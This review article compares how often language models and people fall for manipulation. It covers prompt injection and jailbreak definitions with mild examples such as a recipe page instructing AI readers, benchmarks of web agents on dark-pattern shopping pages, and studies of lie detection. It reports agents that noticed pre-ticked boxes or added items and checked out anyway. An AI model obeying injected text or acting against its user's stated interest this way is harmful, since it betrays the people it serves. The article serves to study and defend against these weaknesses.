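# How easily language models are tricked, compared with people

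## What counts as tricking a model or a person

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. With the right wording, an attacker may get such a chatbot to disclose private data or do something its owner has forbidden. People also fall for lies, scams and misleading websites. Research on tricking models comes mostly from security researchers, while psychologists have done most of the research on people. The two fields use different terms and measures, which have to be reconciled before their findings can be compared.

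Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, argued in January 2026 that current language models are "far more gullible than people". In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, they describe a driver at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and fries and also tells the worker to disregard earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, but language models, they write, do the equivalent of handing over the money.

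Schneier and Raghavan attribute the worker's refusal to three layers of defence. Instinct lets people judge tone, motive and risk from very little information, and makes them careful about actions that could go badly wrong or can't be undone. Through social learning, people pick up a group's norms and remember who has helped and who has cheated. Institutional training covers the employer's procedures and approvals, and when to fetch a manager because a request falls outside the routine. Together these layers give the worker a sense of what the job normally involves, who is asking, and what the role permits. Schneier and Raghavan say people also have an "interruption reflex", the habit of stopping to reconsider when something seems off.

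They admit that these layers of defence can fail. Con artists study them and often work slowly, changing how the victim sees the situation before any money changes hands. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams built entire fake businesses to deceive their victims, and today's "pig-butchering" frauds rely on trust that online scammers build over many exchanges. A telephone hoaxer posing as a police officer has also deceived drive-through restaurant staff.

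Schneier and Raghavan's essay reports no experiment and gives no success rate for tricking models or people. Some of their support is anecdote, such as the story of a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. That system failed to reject an absurd order, but nobody deceived it. They attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to choices that developers make in training, and they consider the missing interruption reflex an engineering deficiency, but they say nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in how language models work.

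### Terms

Jussim, Stevens and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific Gullibility*, define "gullible" as easily deceived or cheated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Awareness and belief are hard to establish in a model, so the workable test for both models and people is behaviour. A trick has worked when the target does something that the attacker wanted and that the target, or whoever the target works for, would have rejected if they had known the facts.

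An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it browse, send messages, run code or make payments. One example is an assistant that reads a family's email and books their train tickets. The *scaffold* is the software that shows the model its surroundings and carries out its actions. It matters for any comparison with people because it determines what the model sees of a page or message.

*Prompt injection* is text that an attacker writes to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, attributes the weakness to the way an application combines untrusted input with a prompt from a more trusted party. In the direct form, the user types the text, as when a customer tells a shop's support chatbot to set aside the shop's rules and explain how it calculates discounts. In the indirect form, the text is in material that the model reads during another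 task. For example, a recipe page might include a line asking any AI reader to end its summary with a rhyme, and the person who wanted the recipe would not know why the rhyme was there.

Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one demonstration, they placed an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, where a search application running on GPT-4 would retrieve it. Agents have since made the problem worse. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), they are more exposed to these attacks than chatbots with web search because they fetch material from many sources on their own, feed the result of one tool into the next, and act with less supervision. The hostile instructions may arrive in an email, a PDF, a database record, an image, an audio file or a message from another agent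 that an attacker has compromised.

A *jailbreak* is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model refuses to write insults, a user who gets a mild one by presenting it as a line for a school play has jailbroken it. Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with direct prompt injection because the user misleads the model in both. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's goal. In direct prompt injection, the attacker wants something that is prohibited in that setting, such as a shop's pricing method, which the same model might properly reveal in an internal audit. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants something that is prohibited in every setting, such as help with a biological weapon. An agent can therefore resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

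Writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently, which can lead readers to misinterpret results. In March 2024, the software developer Simon Willison complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He also faulted an earlier NIST taxonomy for classifying jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. NIST's 2025 glossary defines the two terms separately but lists both under direct prompting attacks. Schneier and Raghavan use "prompt injection" in the broad sense. One of their examples is a chatbot that refuses to explain a weapon but will put the same details into a story, which is a jailbreak as defined above.

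An *adversarial example* is an input, such as an image or a piece of text, that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, so that a system misjudges it. In the textbook case, someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a cat and an image classifier labels it a toaster, though people still see a cat.

Attacks on people have their own names. *Phishing* uses deceptive messages or websites to get people to reveal sensitive data such as passwords. A *pretext* is a false identity or situation that makes a harmful request look legitimate, like the camera crew that Schneier and Raghavan imagine coming to the restaurant to "film a commercial". A *dark pattern* is an interface that steers users into choices they did not intend, such as a subscription page with a bright button for renewing and a faint grey link for cancelling.

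The usual measure for these attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. If the line on the recipe page produces a rhyme in 20 of 100 summaries, the rate is 20%. Some studies instead count the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The rate also depends on the model, the scaffold and the strength of the attack. In InjecAgent, a 2024 test of indirect prompt injection, attacks on an agent running on GPT-4 succeeded between 24% and 47% of the time, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

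### How gullible people are

The comparison also needs a fair account of how easily people are tricked, which psychologists disagree about. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe that people depend heavily on what others tell them, even though those others often have their own interests and sometimes gain by lying. Listeners with no protection against this could hardly have kept benefiting from communication, so the researchers infer that people have a set of mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which weigh a message by its content and by the sender's competence and motives.

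Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, but it is the opposite of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians move among strangers without fear of collision, yet they track everyone's path without noticing that they do, and they pay closer attention when somebody lurches towards them.

Their account also separates understanding a message from accepting it. A listener has to work out what a speaker wants before deciding whether to go along with it. A speaker who makes a request normally claims enough authority to expect compliance, and the listener may reject that claim. The drive-through worker can understand the demand for the cash without accepting it. This separation is less secure in a model, because the instructions it should obey and the material it should only read arrive as one stream of text.

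The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had argued that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with effort. In a typical experiment, participants read statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. In some trials a distraction interfered with the signal. If acceptance comes first, participants who miss the word "false" should later remember the statement as true, and they did. Sperber and colleagues reply that the falsehood of a statement about a Hopi word had no consequences for participants, so they had no reason to make the effort to check. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the design in 2005 with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as that a certain man is a good father, automatic acceptance disappeared. In comparisons with models, participants with nothing at stake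 may therefore look more credulous than they would be with their own money at risk.

Vigilance appears early in life. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds prefer the testimony of a kind informant to that of a mean one. Around four, children begin to recognise a lie when they know that the speaker means to deceive them, and they get better at this over the next two years. These findings lend a little support to Schneier and Raghavan's remark that models fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader", but the paper did not test those tricks, and scammers use flattery and urgency on adults because they often work. Vigilance also does not make people good at detecting lies. Sperber and colleagues note that even trained observers struggle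 to tell from a speaker's behaviour whether they are lying, even when the speaker is three years old. People also show a *truth bias*, a tendency to judge messages as honest more often than not, whether or not they are.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, has taken the argument furthest. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues against the view that people are "strongly gullible", meaning that they habitually accept harmful messages because they defer too much to others. He followed it with a book, *Not Born Yesterday*, in 2020. Harkness (2020), who interviewed him about the book, relays his reading of the Milgram experiments, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give other people what seemed to be agonising electric shocks. Volunteers who believed the set-up was real were less likely to obey than those who voiced doubts, so some of the obedience may have come from people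 who suspected that the shocks were fake. In the outline of a lecture at the University of New England, also called *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier cites mass persuasion that failed, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. When people do accept a false confession or buy a quack remedy, he blames flaws in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

*Book Review*, a critical review on the anthropology site Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are discerning but disputes Mercier's conclusion that deception is therefore rare and seldom succeeds. The reviewer has a point, because a great deal of fraud can succeed even if the average listener is discerning. A swindler can choose whom to approach and how many, and a message that fools only one recipient in a thousand still finds a thousand victims in a mailing of a million. Mercier's evidence still counts against treating people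 as an easy baseline that any competent machine should beat.

### Three questions in one phrase

"More gullible" can mean that a model falls for the same tricks more often than a person does, that it falls for tricks no person would fall for, or that an attacker with unlimited tries always gets through eventually. Schneier and Raghavan make all three claims. For the first, they say that flattery and false urgency, which are ordinary human tricks, work better on models. For the second, they describe a model that rejects a forbidden request as plain text but accepts it as a picture made of keyboard characters. For the third, they describe an endless supply of injection attacks waiting to be discovered. The claims are independent, so a model could spot ordinary scams better than most adults and still obey a string of symbols that a person would take for a printing error.

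Finding out how often the same trick works on models and on people requires a *matched comparison*, a study in which both face the same manipulation in the same task. Such a study measures the *gap*, which is how often the manipulation works on a model minus how often it works on a person. If a misleading checkout page tricked an agent in 50% of runs and tricked 30% of shoppers, the gap would be 20 percentage points. It would be negative if the shoppers were tricked more often. The gap can't be calculated from crime statistics and incident reports, because they record successful attacks that somebody noticed and leave out most failed attempts.

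Evidence for tricks that work only on models comes from adversarial examples and from experiments that change a feature of the text that people barely notice. In one experiment Willison describes, researchers reworded attacks so that their style no longer resembled the model's internal format, while the meaning for a human reader stayed the same. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the model was responding to something other than meaning. One such case is enough to show that a machine-only weakness exists, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find one in ordinary use. A fair comparison would also require looking for tricks that work on people but not on models.

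Because attackers can keep trying, tests should allow many attempts, preferably with *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defence behaves. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* records that success rates for prompt injection fell over time as training methods improved. Help Net Security, in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, reported that success reaches about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. Both can be true, because a low success rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of success over many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 50% rate over ten attempts would then correspond to under 7% for a single attempt, and a hundred attempts would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success.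 Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who learns from failures does better than this calculation and one who keeps repeating a failing approach does worse.

No finite number of tests can prove that something is always true. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable in their essay, but they also say they do not know whether anyone could build an immune model. The evidence supports only the second, more cautious statement. Comparable figures for people are harder to get because people remember earlier attempts, as a worker would if the same driver asked for the cash drawer twice.

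## People and web agents on the same deceptive pages

Dark patterns suit matched comparisons of people and web agents because they are common on shopping sites and their outcome is easy to check. Suppose the task is to buy a bouquet for under $30, and the checkout page has a box for premium shipping already ticked. If the order goes through with premium shipping, the trick has worked, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

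Three studies that first appeared between September and December 2025 compared people and web agents on the same deceptive pages. In the largest, dark patterns worked roughly twice as often on agents as on people, while in the second they worked about equally often on both. The third was too small to resolve this disagreement, but its researchers looked closely at why people and agents fell for each trick.

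### One large gap and one close to zero

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found the large gap. They assembled 700 web tasks, each containing a dark pattern that a careful visitor could avoid while still finishing the errand. For 600 of them, language models generated imitation shops, booking sites and information pages. The other 100 used saved copies of real websites. The patterns were of six kinds:

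- sneaking, which adds items or costs without asking
- urgency, such as a countdown timer
- misdirection, through confusing wording or visual emphasis
- social proof, meaning claims about what other customers bought or liked
- obstruction, which puts hurdles in the way of what the user wants
- forced action, which presents an avoidable step, such as signing up for an account, as compulsory

Six agents attempted the tasks ten times each, with a limit of 15 steps per attempt. Four ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and shared a plain scaffold that showed the model a screenshot with numbered labels on the buttons and links. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Magnitude and OpenAI's o3 with one called Browser Use. Cuvin and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and gave them the same instructions, without mentioning dark patterns. They made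 600 attempts on generated pages and 1,000 on real ones. A dark pattern counted as effective if it produced the unwanted result, even when the person or agent also completed the task.

On the generated pages, the dark patterns worked in 31.0% of human attempts and 59.6% to 78.5% of agent attempts, depending on the agent. On the real pages, they worked in 33.4% of human attempts and 55.0% to 71.4% of agent attempts. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated pages, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the shopping tasks.

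The paper's abstract gives the agents' rate as "over 70%" on both sets of pages, but its results don't support this. Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%) and o3 (59.6%) were below 70% on generated pages, and only GPT-4o exceeded it on real pages.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of trick. These are the rates at which each kind worked on the generated pages:

| Kind of pattern | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
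|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |

The human figures in this table are less precise than the paper suggests. The paper gives standard errors of about two points, which would be right if people had made 600 attempts on each kind of pattern. They made 600 across all six kinds, so the true errors are more like three to six points. Most of the differences are far too large for this to matter. The exception is sneaking, where o3 did about as well as people.

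In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found almost no gap between people and web agents. They used 55 live consumer websites, including Amazon, Domino's and the New York Times, and wrote a browser extension that inserted dark patterns as the pages loaded. Their 313 tasks covered nine types of pattern. The 29 human participants had a median age of 25, were mostly well educated and regularly shopped online. Each worked through 10 to 20 tasks on a university campus, in what the researchers called a simulated shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they had thought the inserted patterns were part of the websites.

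Three of the five agents used Browser Use, one each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents, which work only from screenshots. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .18). One sentence in the method section defines avoidance as choosing the option that the dark pattern promotes, but the worked examples and results use the word in its ordinary, opposite sense.

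SusBench could have missed a five-point gap between people and an agent, but it is very unlikely to have missed one of 30 or 40 points. The error figures in its results imply about 300 scored attempts by people and slightly fewer by each agent, which gives a margin of roughly eight points either way on each gap.

The evidence that people and agents do equally well is much weaker for individual patterns, because each figure comes from only about 30 attempts. When an extra was already selected, people avoided it 44.1% of the time and the agents between 13.3% and 36.7%. Every agent did worse than people here, but no difference between people and agents on any single pattern was statistically significant after correcting for 135 comparisons. Hidden information was the hardest pattern for everyone, with people avoiding it 17.6% of the time and the agents between 8.3% and 14.7%. People and agents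 failed this pattern if they didn't click to reveal the hidden details, even if reading them would have changed nothing.

### How each side goes wrong

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with a single dark pattern. Six agents attempted the tasks on all 16 sites. Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator and decided whether to let it continue.

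Working alone, people avoided 72% of the patterns on average across the 16 sites, so they fell for about 28%, close to the human rates in the two larger studies. Browser Use agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16, or 38%. The ten-point difference is very weak evidence that these agents are easier to trick than people, because each agent has only one scored outcome per site.

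People and agents had trouble with many of the same designs. Only a third of participants unticked a harmful default, and only a fifth found information that the page had disguised as irrelevant. No participant fell for false urgency or for wording meant to shame them, and neither did the agents discussed above. Tang and colleagues conclude that people and agents fail in similar ways but for different reasons.

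People mostly failed through habit. Five participants described scanning a page for whatever "jumps out", and so missed the terms that mattered. Another created an unnecessary account because some websites do require one. Participants in the SusBench study also described acting on reflex, and one said their instinct was to close anything that popped up. That reflex helps against pop-ups, but not against boxes that are already ticked, which the user has to notice and untick.

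The agents tended to continue with the task even when they mentioned the problem in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. On a site that slipped an extra item into the basket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway, whereas seven in ten people avoided the trick. The agents seem to have treated correcting the order as outside their task.

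Some of the agents' successes were accidental. GPT-4o resisted an emotional sales pitch, but it explained that it had picked the first item with a reasonable price. The same shortcut would have failed if the site had listed the promoted product first. This account relies on the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect what caused their actions. Operator explained its actions only after finishing each task, and the human participants also explained theirs in hindsight.

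Operator did better than the other agents in one important respect. It avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If stopping counts as resisting, Operator resisted all 16 and the gap is negative. But stopping helps only if the user then gives the right answer. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI's computer-use agent often asked for confirmation too. To keep their experiment running, they had another model reply for the user. That model approved every request for permission, so pausing gave the agent no protection.

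When people supervised Operator, the average avoidance rate rose from 72% to about 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. The largest improvement was on harmful defaults, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. With only about 11 people per task in each condition, one person's decision changes a task's rate by about nine percentage points.

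Part of the improvement came from supervisors' caution. They often stopped the recording when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, which avoided the trick but left the task unfinished. Supervisors also paid less attention to the page than people working alone. When asked whether they had noticed manipulative design, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those working alone. Several participants admitted they had looked only at the product the agent chose.

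### Bigger models, longer reasoning and warnings

Cuvin and colleagues report that more capable models can be easier to trick. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Dark patterns worked on 43.8% of attempts by the smallest model, 58.8% and 72.6% for the two in between, and 73.7% for the largest. The paper's text gives 38.5% for the smallest model, but the rate still rises with model size.

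A good part of that rise may come from greater competence. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of its tasks and the largest 38.6%, and a model that can't use the page may never reach the trick. Other results in the same paper also suggest this. Six other open models and two computer-use agents fell for between 23% and 65% of the patterns, and the two with the lowest rates were small models that failed outright in 65% and 70% of their runs. If failed runs triggered no dark pattern, leaving them out puts all eight agents between 64% and 78%, and much of the weaker models' apparent resistance disappears.

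Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for more deceptive patterns when Cuvin and colleagues allowed it more reasoning, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). The patterns worked on 38.5% of attempts with an allowance of 256 tokens, 57.7% with 2,048 and 71.2% with 16,384. Between the second and third settings, the share of completed tasks fell from 38.5% to 26.9%, so the model wasn't encountering more tricks because it had become better at the tasks. More reasoning made little difference to o3, which was tricked on 67.2% of attempts at low effort and 70.2% at high effort.

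One example shows how extra reasoning can hurt. Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With the small reasoning allowance, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and bought a different air fryer. With the large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue to quality and chose Air Fryer B. In another case, a model correctly identified a double negative as a deceptive pattern, but then got the logic wrong and agreed to share the user's data.

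Warnings helped, but the agents were still tricked more often than people. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the instructions of the four plain-scaffold agents lowered the rate at which they were tricked by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling the agents which kind of pattern was on the page and how to avoid it lowered the rate by an average of about 29 points. That left rates of 39.4% to 50.0%, compared with 31.0% for people who had received no warning. The second warning also assumed perfect detection, which is unrealistic because the models found the patterns in 63% to 73% of tasks when they had to look for them themselves.

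An even blunter hint made almost no difference. The researchers ran GLM-4.5V, another open model, on the same tasks with three different web addresses in its instructions. It fell for 66.7% of the deceptive patterns when the address sounded like an ordinary shop's, and 65.0% when the address described the site as evil and intended to trick visitors.

### Why the two larger studies disagree

In both studies, the patterns worked on people in about a third of attempts. The results for models conflict, but the choice of models can't explain this because three of them appear in both studies.

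| Who did the task | Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% and 37.6% (two scaffolds) |

Cuvin and colleagues did not make their pages harder in response to agents' results, although their method allowed it. A model wrote a dark pattern, an agent attempted the task, and the outcome could guide a harder version, but they ran only one round. Human checkers then discarded almost 70% of the candidates for faults such as being unsolvable or repeating an existing pattern. Tuning pages against agents also can't explain the results on real websites, where the gap between people and agents was still at least 22 points.

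The selection of those real websites could also have biased the comparison. A Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier picked pages likely to contain dark patterns, and people then checked them. This should have favoured patterns that a language model can recognise, which if anything would make the test easier for agents. But a Gemini agent also adapted the errands to fit the pages, and nobody knows whether that led other agents into the patterns more often than it led people.

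The 15-step limit probably matters little. Agents finished nearly all the tasks on clean pages within it, and running out of steps would more often produce a failed task than an unwanted purchase. The limit could have hurt agents on obstruction tasks, where avoiding the trick takes extra steps, but Cuvin and colleagues did not test a longer one. Sample size isn't the explanation either, because SusBench had few participants but enough attempts to reveal a 30-point gap.

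The scaffold affects how well a model avoids particular tricks. In SusBench, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements with Browser Use and 65.5% with Anthropic's screenshot-only agent. Browser Use also reads the page's code, so it could draw a box around a close button that was hard to see. When advertisements were disguised as ordinary buttons, the same model avoided only 46.7% with Browser Use, compared with 83.9% with screenshots alone. The box around the fake button sometimes cut off the small label that identified it as an advertisement. Over the whole benchmark, these effects largely cancelled out.

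The similar results of Cuvin and colleagues' four plain-scaffold agents don't show that the weakness lies mainly in the models, as they argue. Those agents used different models with the same scaffold, so the scaffold could just as well be responsible. Their lowest rate came from o3 with Browser Use, the scaffold that three of the SusBench agents used, but it was still 59.6%, while no SusBench agent went above 38%.

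The two computer-use agents are a more direct check, because Cuvin and colleagues also ran them, on 60 tasks each. Similar agents, scored in a similar way, did much worse on the DECEPTICON pages than on SusBench. Anthropic's agent fell for 46.6% of the DECEPTICON patterns and OpenAI's for 41.7%, but these rates include runs that failed outright, which were 27.6% and 38.3% of the total. Leaving out those failures gives about 64% and 68%, compared with 37.6% and 36.3% on SusBench, where Guo and colleagues similarly left out runs in which the agent never dealt with the pattern.

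The two studies also tested different tricks. SusBench has no category for urgency or obstruction, two of the three kinds of trick on which agents in DECEPTICON did worst relative to people. Both studies tested the third kind, social proof, but their results conflict. In DECEPTICON, it worked in 60.0% to 94.1% of agent attempts and 17.7% of human ones. In SusBench, it worked in about 7% of agent attempts and 9% of human ones.

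The most likely reason is where the false claim appeared. Guo and colleagues typically attached it to something the user had not asked for, such as a pop-up stating that 99% of customers add the protection plan. An agent sent to buy a laptop can decline the plan. In DECEPTICON, the claim seems to have been attached to one of the products, since the researchers' warning was to pick a different item. If the task is to buy "the best" air fryer, popularity looks like relevant evidence, and the agent can't just decline because it has to buy something. People faced the same choice and mostly ignored the claim, so the agents still have a real weakness, though a narrower one than a general tendency to follow the crowd.

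The third study, by Tang and colleagues, complicates this explanation because all six agents resisted social proof, as well as false claims of scarcity and popularity that the mock shop attached to particular products. But the study tested each pattern on only one site, and an agent that always takes the first reasonably priced item will pass or fail depending on how the page lists its products.

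The published rates suggest that the mix of tricks explains only part of the disagreement. Leaving urgency, obstruction and social proof out of the generated pages shrinks GPT-5's gap with people from 40 points to 23, which is still far larger than the gap SusBench found. The real websites also count against this explanation, because only 15 of those 100 tasks involved these three kinds of trick, while nearly half involved sneaking.

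SusBench and DECEPTICON agree fairly well on sneaking. The nearest equivalent in SusBench is a preselected extra, which tricked people 55.9% of the time and agents 63.3% to 86.7% of the time. In DECEPTICON, sneaking on generated pages tricked people 54.5% of the time and agents 50.0% to 86.2% of the time. A moderate gap between people and agents on unrequested extras is therefore the best-supported finding in these studies, and it fits with Tang and colleagues seeing agents notice a ticked box and move on.

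Some of the remaining difference may come from how much choice each errand left. Many of the SusBench instructions specified an exact product, colour and size, so anything else on the page was clearly unnecessary. Errands like the air fryer one leave room for a false claim to influence the choice. Nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would run both people and agents on the same pages and vary only how precise the errand is, or only where the false claim appears.

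Newer work has started using controls of that kind, though for other tricks. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs an honest chart with a misleading one and keeps the task, available actions and scoring the same. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) returns to shopping pages in simulated environments, *DIBench* (2026) covers agents that operate phones, and *Don't Click That* (2026) is about training web agents to resist deceptive pages. None of them is known to repeat the comparison with people. The human figure in that comparison has been measured at around 30% three times, while the agent figures come from models from 2025 or earlier.

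## Spotting lies and hidden motives

A person or an agent on a shopping page can fall for a false claim without ever considering whether it is true. In lie-detection experiments, judges have to consider this, because they read or watch a statement and then say whether it is a lie. People and language models are both poor at this, and they have differed mainly in how readily they answer "true". Other experiments test whether they trust advice less when the adviser stands to gain from it, a skill that matters more for avoiding scams.

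### Why people believe most of what they hear

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, holds that people are usually honest and that listeners usually believe them without considering whether they might be lying. Listeners consider it only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a clash with known facts. David Markowitz, a deception researcher at Michigan State University, gives a practical reason for this in Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*: doubting everyone all the time would take a lot of effort and strain relationships.

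Believing most messages also makes a judge more accurate when most messages are honest. Suppose a trusting judge accepts 98% of honest messages and catches only 16% of lies, while a suspicious judge accepts 60% of honest messages and catches 90% of lies. If *q* is the share of messages that are lies, *t* the share of honest messages the judge accepts and *d* the share of lies the judge catches, then accuracy is (1 − *q*)*t* + *qd*. For 1,000 messages, that gives:

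| Number of lies | Trusting judge's accuracy | Suspicious judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.9% | 61.5% |
| 500 | 57.0% | 75.0% |
| 900 | 24.2% | 87.0% |

When only 50 messages are lies, the suspicious judge misses five and the trusting judge misses 42, but the suspicious judge also wrongly accuses 380 honest people. Trust is the better policy here unless a missed lie does far more harm than a false accusation, as it might if the lie is a request to transfer someone's savings. An attacker can also exploit this sensible default by sending the target many more lies than it would normally receive.

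The standard human baseline comes from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which pooled results from more than 24,000 judges. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Most laboratory studies use about as many lies as truths, which makes trusting judges look worse than they would in ordinary life, where lies are less common.

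### Truth bias in models

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) compared nearly 1,000 judgments by people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. People judged 59% to 64% of the messages true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true. People were right 50% to 53% of the time. GPT-4 showed no suspicion when nobody asked it about honesty, which is how truth-default theory says people behave.

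The wide range for the models came from the wording of the question. In the pooled results in *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025), models asked a neutral question judged 99% of messages true and caught about 1% of the lies. They caught only 5% when told that a message might be deceptive, and 45% when told that half the messages were lies.

Truth bias counts the honest messages a judge accepts as well as the lies, so it differs from the gap between models and people in accepting lies. If about half the messages were lies, the published ranges imply that people accepted between 56% and 64% of the lies. Models accepted 99% of lies after the neutral question and 55% when they had information on how common lies were. The models' rate was therefore around 40 points higher than people's in the first case, and about the same or slightly lower in the second.

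Those models are now very old. Barkett and colleagues tested eight newer ones on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using the same three kinds of question. Three models trained to reason step by step judged 59% of the reviews genuine on average, compared with 71% for three models from the same companies without that training. The 59% figure is at the bottom of the human range that Markowitz and Hancock reported, although Barkett and colleagues say in their abstract that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people. Their study included no human participants, and the earlier human figures came partly from other kinds of message.

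Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of genuine reviews but caught only 16% of fakes, much like the trusting judge in the example above. When the question mentioned deception, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 75% of fakes and was right 74.5% of the time overall. The same question made Claude 3.7 Sonnet too suspicious, and it judged only 29% of the reviews genuine. Step-by-step reasoning can't fully explain these differences, because DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was far more trusting than its non-reasoning model V3. The o3 result may also overstate the model's ability to spot fakes, since the reviews have been public since 2011 and were probably in its training data.

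*The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. In several of them, the main problem was that the model was too suspicious. When speakers described their feelings about friends, it judged 71.7% of them honest and was right 57.5% of the time. But when interviewers questioned people about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of them had cheated and were lying about it. Higley reports that in one experiment, it was right about 85.8% of the liars but only 19.5% of the honest speakers.

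A judge that too readily calls statements lies does worst when most people are honest. On interviews where people had been right more than 70% of the time, Gemini did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic share of lies. Asking the model to play an FBI agent or an undergraduate didn't meaningfully change its accuracy or bias.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether expert knowledge helps models spot lies. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court transcripts, cheating interviews and descriptions of friends. Markowitz and Levine collected the main publications behind seven theories of deception, including Levine's own. For each statement, software retrieved six relevant passages from one theory's publications and gave them to the model. The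 models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, almost exactly the human average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis.

The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a large effect on bias. Models using the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable detail as a sign of lying, judged 32.2% of statements true, compared with 88.1% for models using truth-default theory. Even the runs without retrieved passages had the theory's core principles in their instructions, so a short description may be enough to make a model much more trusting or much more suspicious. The overall average of 58.3% judged true therefore doesn't measure how trusting these models are by default, although it is close to the human level.

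Accuracy may have stayed low because the text of a lie often contains no reliable sign of lying. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for various statements and recorded whether they believed what they argued. Features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns, were not significantly related to whether the writer believed the argument. Language models did little better than chance. They tended to treat factually correct claims as honest, even though a writer can argue for a true claim without believing it. Larger models had the same truth bias as smaller ones, but asking models to reason step by step made them too suspicious.

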